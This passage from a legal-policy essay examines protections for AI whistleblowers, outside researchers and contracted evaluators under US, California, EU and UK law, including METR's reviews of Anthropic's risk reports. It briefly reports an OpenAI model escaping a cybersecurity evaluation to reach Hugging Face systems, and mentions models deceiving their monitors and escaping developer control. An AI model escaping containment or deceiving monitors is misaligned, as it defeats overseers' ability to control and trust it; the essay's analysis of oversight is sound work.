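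A company can withdraw a voluntary promise whenever it likes, but it would have more trouble withdrawing it for research already done. The source in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* won because he had relied on the newspapers' promise, and a researcher who tested a model in reliance on a published safe harbor could make a similar argument. The Ninth Circuit's decision in the Uber case may also help her, because if a company cannot make past access lawful by approving it afterward, withdrawing approval should not make that access unlawful.

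A researcher halfway through a long study has less protection, because the company can still forbid the remaining tests. She would then have to stop or continue at her own risk. Companies could give her time to finish by promising several months' notice before ending a safe harbor.

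## What protects employees who report or publish concerns about AI?

In the invented example, an employee of the AI company told a reporter that internal tests matched the nonprofit's result. To protect her job, she needs a statute or contract that forbids the company from firing her. A safe harbor for outside researchers would not help her, because the company can punish her through her job. The First Amendment would not help either, because it restrains the government but not private employers.

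Congress has protected whistleblowers at private companies through more than twenty separate laws for particular industries and kinds of wrongdoing, such as unsafe aircraft and securities fraud, rather than one general law. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that these laws generally do not cover warnings about AI safety.

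### Four questions for every anti-retaliation law

An anti-retaliation law has to specify who it covers, what they may report, to whom they may report it, and how a retaliation claim works, including the proof required and the remedies available. An employee usually gets no remedy if the law does not cover them, or if they report the wrong kind of problem or go to the wrong recipient, even when the retaliation is clear.

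The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a typical example. It protects people who work for publicly traded companies or their contractors when they report certain kinds of fraud or violations of securities rules to a federal agency, to Congress, or to a supervisor or internal investigator. A worker who suffers retaliation has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can win back her job and lost pay. At a publicly traded AI company, the law would probably protect an engineer who reported that executives had lied to investors about a safety test, but it would not protect one who reported a danger that the company had honestly disclosed, however serious the danger was.

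In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Paul Somers, a vice president at a real estate company, told senior managers that he suspected securities violations, and the company fired him. He missed the deadline to file under Sarbanes-Oxley, so he sued under Dodd-Frank, which offers double back pay and lets workers go straight to court. He lost because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC, and he had told only his employer. Companies usually ask employees to raise concerns internally first, but an employee who does so can lose the stronger remedy if the company fires her before she contacts the SEC.

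*Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) concerned what a whistleblower must prove. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew his reports. UBS fired him soon afterward, citing its finances. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that UBS must have intended to retaliate. The Supreme Court held, again unanimously, that Sarbanes-Oxley requires no such intent. The worker has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. In 2025, the appeals court ordered a new trial over a different flaw in the jury instructions.

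Suppose an AI company is cutting 40 jobs, and a manager selects a safety tester for layoff partly because her warnings have slowed his projects. Under the rule in *Murray*, her warnings contributed to the decision even if he bears her no grudge and sincerely thinks she would be happier elsewhere. The company can win only with strong evidence that it would have chosen her anyway, such as a staff ranking it completed before she spoke up.

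### Leaks to the press

The Ninth Circuit held in *Tides v. Boeing* (2011) that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect employees who take their concerns to the press. Boeing had fired two auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, in 2007 after they talked to a Seattle newspaper about problems with the company's internal controls. They argued that the law protected them because a news story could bring the problems to the attention of Congress or a regulator. The court rejected this argument because Congress had listed the permitted recipients, and the press was not among them.

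A few American laws give broader protection. In 1982, a federal court in Kansas protected a construction worker who had told a newspaper about hazards at his workplace. But most laws for private employees resemble Sarbanes-Oxley, and so do the new rules and proposals for AI. The employee in the invented example would have been much safer sending the test results to a state attorney general than to a reporter.

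### OpenAI's exit agreements

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticize it. It threatened to cancel equity they had already earned (vested equity) if they refused. Kokotajlo refused because he wanted to be free to criticize OpenAI publicly, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

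The news site Vox reported on the agreements that May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless the promise was mutual. It did so under public pressure and without a court order. The threat of losing equity could still have kept former employees from criticizing the company, even if OpenAI never carried it out.

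In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were still legal. They asked AI companies to:

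- stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risks;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization;
- let employees criticize the company publicly as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request goes furthest, because it would let employees reveal company secrets once they decided that the official channels had failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, people should use it first.

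Whistleblowers also complained to the SEC that summer. According to a letter that *The Washington Post* published in July, OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward the government might pay them. An SEC rule, which also applies to private companies, forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees waive such rewards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. No SEC case against OpenAI over the agreements has been widely reported.

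The SEC's rule bars a company from blocking reports to the regulator, but does not stop the company from paying people not to criticize it in public. The rule would therefore not have settled Kokotajlo's dispute.

### A disputed dismissal

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues write that in the weeks before, she had objected to a risky product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone. Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern at AI companies, but it is unclear from the two public accounts which is right.

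Their claim that almost no one could prove such a firing was retaliation is too pessimistic, at least in California. Since 2024, California courts have presumed retaliation when an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain protected reports, though the employer can rebut this by giving a legitimate reason. The worker can then try to show that the reason was false, for example by showing that the company had ignored similar complaints about people who raised no concerns.

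An executive in her position might have more trouble showing that the law protected what she said. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers reports of conduct that the employee reasonably believes is illegal. It protects an argument that a product is unwise, or that its age checks are weak, only if she had reason to think that launching the product would break a law.

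### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, protects some warnings about conduct that is legal. Its whistleblower rules apply to "frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The rules protect only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A member of a safety team would usually qualify, but a salesperson who saw an alarming test result would not, nor would a contractor.

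The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the things on a short list:

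- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The employee does not have to wait for anyone to be hurt, since a foreseeable risk is enough. But the harm must come from a "single incident". If a chatbot's bad advice contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate conversations, the total would exceed 50, but each incident would involve only one death. A fall in the company's share price does not count as property damage.

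The employee may also report that the company has violated SB 53. Sayidali and colleagues omit this when they say that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. The law forbids frontier developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and requires those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to follow the safety plans they publish. A safety researcher whose employer skipped a promised test could report that without estimating whether the risk meets the catastrophic threshold.

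A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem, but the law does not protect publication. The company may not use a contract to prevent such a report. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Every quarter, they must share reports with their officers and directors, but a report may not be shared with any officer or director accused in it.

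The rules on proof resemble those in *Murray*. Once the employee shows that her report was a contributing factor in the retaliation, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it had independent reasons. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. For someone with a mortgage, this could matter more than an award three years later. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. The whistleblower rules do not mention back pay, but they leave remedies under other California laws available.

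Critics thought the final text gave up too much. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards critics had sought. An earlier version had also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 in place for everyone else, so "illusion" is too strong a word for the result. The salesperson who sees an alarming test result can still report a suspected violation of SB 53 under the older law. She cannot safely report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, though her colleague on the safety team could.

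In the invented example, the company announced that its chatbot gave unsafe answers 3% of the time, but its own tests apparently showed 12%. If the unsafe answers included expert help with biological weapons, the announcement could be a false statement about catastrophic risk, which any employee could report. If they were mostly bad medical advice, the employee would have to rely on section 1102.5 and a reasonable belief that the company had illegally misled its customers.

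### New York and Illinois

New York protects more people who warn about dangers that break no law. Section 740 of its labor law covers current and former employees and many independent contractors at any private company. They may report conduct that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The law sets no minimum number of deaths. Workers must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, but there are exceptions, for example if they reasonably fear that the company will destroy evidence. Remedies include reinstatement, lost pay, and punitive damages for willful or malicious retaliation.

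Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states, which mostly protect reports of legal violations. Illinois became another exception in January 2025, when its Whistleblower Act began protecting employees who report a substantial and specific danger to workers, public health or safety. Unlike New York's law, the Illinois law does not cover genuine independent contractors.

Illinois lawmakers also passed a frontier AI safety bill in 2026, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted. IAPP's *A view from DC* identified mandatory outside audits as the bill's main distinguishing feature. The older general law may help an employee more than rules aimed only at catastrophic risks.

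Protection under these state laws depends largely on where someone works. An engineer in an AI company's New York office could be protected for warning a regulator about a dangerous but lawful model, while a contractor doing the same job in San Francisco might have no protection.

### Three federal proposals

A federal law would remove many of these differences. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with five colleagues from both parties on May 15, 2025. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025), the sponsors argued that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage people from reporting to the government.

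The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is a bill that would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Federal employees have long had protection for reporting substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, so courts would have earlier decisions to follow.

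The wording protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger, so a company might argue that an employee's first warning did not qualify because nobody had yet had a chance to act. That argument would be weak if she reasonably believed the company already knew about the danger. Congress could prevent the argument by protecting reports of the danger itself.

Sayidali and colleagues apply Grassley's bill to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had warned the government beforehand that the test environment was insecure, SB 53 would have protected her only if she connected the problem to a possible catastrophe or a violation of that law. Under Grassley's bill, she would need only a reasonable belief that the company was neglecting a specific danger to public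 safety or national security.

Under the bill, workers would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, they could go to federal court and ask for a jury. A worker who won would get her job back, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal fees. The bill adopts the burden of proof from an aviation whistleblower law, which uses the same contributing-factor test as *Murray*. No contract could waive these rights or force a worker into private arbitration first.

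The bill would have helped Kokotajlo only in part. It forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", so a company probably could not cancel a former employee's equity because he had written to Congress. But it protects only reports to officials, members of Congress and people inside the company, so OpenAI could still have asked him to promise not to criticize it in the newspapers.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed protections nearly identical to those in the 2025 bill as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The 2025 bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with adding them.

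The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. Its whistleblower section copies most of Grassley's bill, including the ban on forced arbitration and the double back pay. However, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law or regulations, and drops Grassley's wording on stolen technology and dangers a company fails to address.

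The draft also covers disclosures that would qualify under the whistleblower law for federal employees, which includes substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A court might therefore protect an AI engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law. But the engineer's lawyer would have to persuade the court to apply a provision about government workers to a private company, and the provision does not mention national security. Copying the danger standard into the draft would make the protection much more reliable.

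| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Defense bill amendment | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Substantial and specific dangers that break no law | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately | Yes, in nearly identical terms | Uncertain, through the law for federal employees |
| Ban on forced arbitration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees | Nearly identical | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |
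| Reports to the press | No | No | No |

None of the three had become law by early December 2026. Grassley's bill went to the Senate's health, education and labor committee the day he introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no later action as of June 2026. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups had urged the health committee's chairman to back the bill.

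The amendment depended on the defense bill. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's version had come only from the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Grassley and Coons had proposed the amendment but still needed other lawmakers to agree to include it.

Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covers audits, transparency and emergency orders, but none of its nine sections is about whistleblowers. The bill went to committee, where a sponsor was pressing for a September vote, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill still in committee in September.

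The two House texts could also weaken state protection. For three years, the June draft would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could override three state laws on frontier developers. General laws such as New York's section 740 would remain in force. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would block new state obligations on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but does not list whistleblower protection among them. California might therefore keep its anti-retaliation rules but lose the safety rules whose violations employees can report. Employees could still report breaches of the new federal rules under section 1102.5, which also covers federal law.

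### Public disclosure in the European Union and Britain

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive comes closer to the right that the OpenAI and DeepMind employees requested. It covers contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. It protects people who go to the press if they have already reported to the authorities, either directly or after trying their employer, and the authorities have taken no appropriate action within three months (six in justified cases). They can go to the press immediately if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, or that reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation or achieve little, for example because the authorities are colluding with the company.

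British law can protect a worker who publishes a concern after telling only her employer, or without telling anyone first if she reasonably believes the employer would punish her for reporting it. But she must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must persuade an employment tribunal that publishing was reasonable. The tribunal considers whom she told, how serious the problem was and how the employer had responded. The conditions are looser for an "exceptionally serious" failure, though publication must still be reasonable.

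Suppose a researcher tells her manager that a model gives usable instructions for making a toxin, and the manager does nothing for a month. If she then goes to a newspaper, British law may protect her because she told her employer first. The EU directive would protect her only if the danger was imminent or obvious, or if she had good reason to distrust the authorities. American law would usually not protect her.

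The two systems also differ on what she may report. British law covers dangers to health and safety even if nobody has broken a rule. The directive covers breaches of EU law in particular fields, as well as conduct that defeats the purpose of those rules. The EU's AI Act extended the directive to cover violations of the Act, and protection for people who report them began on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts reports in any official EU language and lets people send them and receive replies without giving a name.

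During the tool's first eight months, users could claim the directive's protection only if their report also concerned a field it already covered, such as product safety or privacy. Their main safeguard was anonymity, which is weak when only a few people have seen a document. Once the directive applies, if a worker shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, courts presume that her employer retaliated. An employee in California can also report to the AI Office, but European law probably cannot stop an American employer from firing her there.

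### Companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A rival could save months by learning how a competitor trained a model. A red-team report may contain prompts that still get past the model's safeguards, and a description of weak security could help someone steal the model. Employees may also see one alarming experiment but not the five that contradicted it. If staff expect every draft risk assessment to reach a newspaper, they may write less candidly.

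These reasons justify restricting publication more than restricting reports to the government, and most of the laws make that distinction. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and requires the attorney general to strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing the reports on. The EU directive even permits publishing a trade secret, if the person meets its conditions and reasonably believes that publishing it is necessary to expose the breach.

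The federal immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law, which leaves a gap for AI workers. A contractor in California who sent the government a confidential report about a danger that broke no law could face a trade-secret claim and lose the contract. SB 53 only partly closes this gap because it protects only certain safety staff.

A confidential channel also does little good if nobody who receives the report can judge it. An attorney general's office has lawyers but may have no one who can tell whether a model is deceiving its monitors. The Right to Warn signatories wanted the recipients to include an independent expert organization, which would help. Companies already trust selected outside evaluators with similar material, which weakens any objection they might raise that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

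Employees also have to be careful about how they gather evidence. Grassley's bill protects only a "lawful act", so a worker who broke into a colleague's account to find proof could lose protection even if the proof was genuine. Copying thousands of files when a few would support the report gives the company a separate reason to fire her. She is safer reporting what she saw in her own work and telling investigators which other records to request.

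## What protects evaluators whom AI companies hire or admit?

California's SB 53 protects some of an AI company's own safety staff, but not an outside evaluator who reads the same files. Because the evaluator has permission to test, anti-hacking and circumvention laws are less of a risk for them than for an uninvited tester. But they still depend on the company for almost everything else, including what they may see, how long they have and whether they can come back. The company may also pay their fee, and the contract often determines what they can publish.

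Some outside reviewers have had less than a week with a model before its release, and others have had more than 20 working days. An evaluator with four days can run its standard tests but has little chance to investigate an odd result. A company that disliked the last report can make the next one weaker by offering less time with the model, without breaking any promise.

An evaluator that publishes more than its nondisclosure terms allow risks a contract claim and probably a trade-secret claim. The Consumer Review Fairness Act does not void those terms, because the evaluator negotiated them. Sometimes the relationship itself is confidential. METR (2026) includes its funding and its relationships with AI companies among the information it sorts by sensitivity. If the public never knew that an evaluator had access to a company, the public won't notice when the company ends that access.

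### METR's reviews of Anthropic

On October 20, 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR based the review only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions.

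METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

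Readers therefore learned which way the withheld evidence pointed but could not examine it. The warning is useful to readers who trust METR, but others cannot tell whether the examples were serious or whether METR read too much into them.

Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing the criticism to be published, but the episode is little evidence of how companies generally use a veto. The public may never learn of a review that a company blocks, so the veto will look harmless if judged only by the published reviews.

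METR got better terms for its next review, published on November 5. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could say whether any of its findings depended significantly on what Anthropic had removed. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

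That review also revealed a difference between the two versions of Anthropic's report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic said AI had accelerated its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording may have been accurate, but it was equally consistent with an acceleration of 1.3.

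An evaluator can also publish its original criticism so that a company's later corrections don't hide it. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a model automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, and recommended the original to readers.

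Suppose the company in the invented example now admits the nonprofit and shows it the internal tests, which do put the rate of unsafe answers at 12%. Under the October terms, the company could stop the nonprofit from publishing anything. Under the November terms, the company could redact the 12% figure, but the nonprofit could still tell readers that it disagreed with the company's figure of 3% and that its reasons rested on redacted results. Most readers would probably guess that the internal tests had found a higher rate.

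### California's registry of auditors

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside audits of AI (CIO Dive). The first requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The enacted text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) differs from earlier versions in ways that matter to evaluators.

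A registered auditor must not have a relationship with the audited company that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee does not count as such a relationship. The auditor may not audit systems it helped to build or run. Its staff may not seek jobs at the company during the audit, and anyone who held a relevant post there in the previous 12 months may not work on the audit. Earlier versions also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterward, but the legislature dropped that rule, so they may apply for jobs there as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's standards instead of these independence rules.

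The auditor must give the audited company a report that includes the results, the limits of the audit and any material gaps in the access or evidence it had. This gives the auditor a legal reason to record that the company withheld something. But the Act does not require anyone to publish the report. Earlier versions would have barred auditors from disclosing confidential information except in certain circumstances. The enacted law leaves confidentiality to the contract, so the company can still sue over a leak, but the state has no specific rule against leaks to enforce.

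The Act's whistleblower clause protects an auditor's employees against the auditor. If a testing firm approves a company's safety controls without examining them, one of its analysts can report this to the attorney general, the Labor Commissioner or the registry, and the firm may not stop her or punish her. But if the firm examines the controls, finds that they don't work and loses the contract as a result, the clause doesn't protect the firm.

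The registry could give the company another way to retaliate. Anyone, including an executive whose company has just received a bad audit, may report an auditor for misconduct, and a violation is grounds for removal from the registry. The auditor gets written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix or contest the problem before being removed.

### Uninvited critics and the registration rule

A company might argue that an outsider who tests its chatbot without registering has conducted an illegal audit. The 2025 version of the bill gave little support for that argument. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, that version covered only audits conducted under a state statute that requires an independent audit. The enacted definition covers any audit of "internal controls, processes, or systems" that are necessary for an AI system to comply with state law, even if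 no statute requires the audit.

The nonprofit's test in the invented example would still fall outside the definition because it counted unsafe answers and did not examine the company's internal controls or its compliance with any law. A group that tests whether a companion chatbot responds properly to users who mention suicide would come closer to meeting the definition, since California requires operators of such chatbots to maintain a protocol on the subject. If the group reports that the company's protocol does not meet state law, it has arguably assessed a process necessary for compliance.

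The company would still have the weaker argument. The Act defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party", and only AI auditors can register. A group that tests on its own initiative could not register, so applying the ban to it would prohibit its work altogether. The rules about an "auditee" who receives a report are also written for audits that somebody has arranged. And a court would be reluctant to read the law as requiring people to register with the state before they may criticize a product, because that would raise a First Amendment problem.

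The risk is greater when a newspaper or foundation pays a group to check a company's compliance, because the group is then working for a third party. The Act sets no specific penalty for unregistered auditors, but California's unfair competition law lets prosecutors, and people who have lost money, sue over unlawful business practices. A critic can reduce the risk by describing what the chatbot did without calling the work an audit or certifying anything. The agency could remove most of the doubt by stating in its regulations that unsolicited testing is not a covered audit.

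### State-designated verification organizations

The second law, SB 813, lets the same agency designate auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organizations. The agency must publish its criteria and procedures by January 1, 2028, a year before the registry is due. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), these organizations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not any payment that depends on the results. The agency must also consider whether an organization reaches its conclusions free from the company's control, including through safeguards in its contracts.

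This could help an evaluator in negotiations. If a company demands the right to rewrite the findings, the evaluator can answer that it might lose the state's designation by agreeing. A right to veto publication is harder to classify, because the evaluator can still reach its own conclusion but might not be able to publish it. The agency could settle this by listing a publication veto among the forms of control that disqualify an organization.

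But SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire one of these organizations. A company that finds the conditions inconvenient can choose a less demanding evaluator, or none. An early version would have let a developer sued over harm from a certified model use the certification as a defense. Under the enacted law, an audit is relevant to such a case but does not decide it. This change reduces companies' incentive to look for a lenient certifier, but also their incentive to hire any certifier at all.

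### Protection from the company under other laws

American whistleblower law protects evaluators a little more, mostly as individuals. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a public company's private contractors. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so the law may now cover a contracted evaluator's employee who reports that Anthropic misled investors. But the workers in *Lawson* sued their own employers, and the decision gives a contractor no right to keep its client.

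The False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, protects contractors as well as employees who try to stop such fraud. It might help an individual evaluator who discovers that a developer lied about safety tests to win a federal contract. It is less clear that an organization could use the law.

European law goes further than either California act. The EU's whistleblower directive can protect an evaluation firm as well as the employee who makes a report, and it forbids canceling a contract for goods or services in retaliation. If an analyst at a Paris evaluation firm reports a violation of the AI Act to the AI Office and the developer cancels the firm's contract in response, the firm could challenge the cancellation. The firm would have no such claim if it lost the contract over a low score that revealed no violation. It may also struggle to enforce the rule against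 a developer with no presence in Europe.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the White House accord

In October 2026, *Politico* obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework that the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess AI companies and their most advanced models. As under SB 813, a company could pay its evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

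Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Such a duty protects an evaluator because a company generally cannot enforce a contract that forbids what the law requires. But the duty would not have covered METR's main criticism in October, that Anthropic's evidence could not rule out a danger. An evaluator would still need the right to publish such a finding, either in its contract or in another part of the law.

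Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would not require evaluators to have a license. Most of the backlash concerned the government's power to stop a dangerous model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought it stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was imprecise and promised to rewrite it. The new wording may determine whether California's independence rules would survive.

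AI companies have separately promised to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments they signed with President Trump on September 29. Anthropic described this as a promise to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to do so by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may sign contracts before they know what they are supposed to check. No widely reported terms specify whether these auditors may publish their findings or what happens if a company dismisses one.

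Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators, alongside METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. It has also written that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. But in December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's Claude models to Accenture's corporate clients. Even without owning Anthropic shares, Accenture could therefore lose business if it concluded that Claude was unsafe.

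### How financial auditors differ

Financial auditors have the same problem, since the companies they audit also pay them. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that turned out to hide enormous debts. Congress tightened the rules in 2002.

In an American public company, independent directors, not executives, must hire, pay and oversee the auditor. If the auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must announce this in a public filing within four business days and describe any significant disagreements with the auditor from roughly the previous two years. It must also ask the auditor to confirm or dispute that description in a letter, and file the letter. These rules still let the company dismiss its auditor over a disagreement. European Union law requires proper grounds for dismissal,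 and a difference of opinion over accounting treatment or audit procedures is not one.

American law also protects auditors who report illegal acts. An auditor who finds a serious illegal act must take it to the company's directors if management does not deal with it. If the directors then fail to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission, the auditor must do so itself, and no private party can sue the auditor over the report's contents. Neither California act gives an AI auditor anything comparable.

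| | Auditor of an American public company | AI auditor under California's 2026 laws |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Independent directors | Left to the company |
| Replacement | Public filing within four business days | No notice required |
| Fee that depends on the result | Banned | Banned for designated organizations |
| Publication | The company publishes the auditor's opinion | The report goes to the company |
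| Serious violation that the company ignores | The auditor must report it and is immune from private suits over the report | No duty to report and no immunity |

Clients can also sue financial auditors for negligence, and investors can sue them over some false or reckless opinions. This liability gives the public more reason to trust an auditor's opinion, but it would suit AI evaluators less well at present. Auditors can defend themselves by showing that they followed detailed standards, while evaluators have no settled method for measuring whether a model might deceive its developer. An evaluator that risked ruinous damages after a catastrophe would probably hedge its findings heavily or refuse the work.

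Several proposals would borrow parts of this system. *Frontier AI Auditing* favors disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and standard contract terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, would hold evaluators to accountants' standards of independence and thinks METR would fail them. He cites METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of them. He also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

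His second objection is more serious, because METR cannot replace the access that Anthropic voluntarily gave it. METR can replace a conflicted reviewer, and it is not short of money, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

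Public notice would be the easiest of these protections to copy, because it does not need a new law. An access agreement could require the company to announce when it ends an evaluator's work or sharply reduces the evaluator's access, and could allow the evaluator to publish a short reply. METR already has something close to this, because it has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025 and people would ask questions if the reviews stopped. A small firm that has never publicly named its client does not have this protection.

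### Secrecy and published evidence

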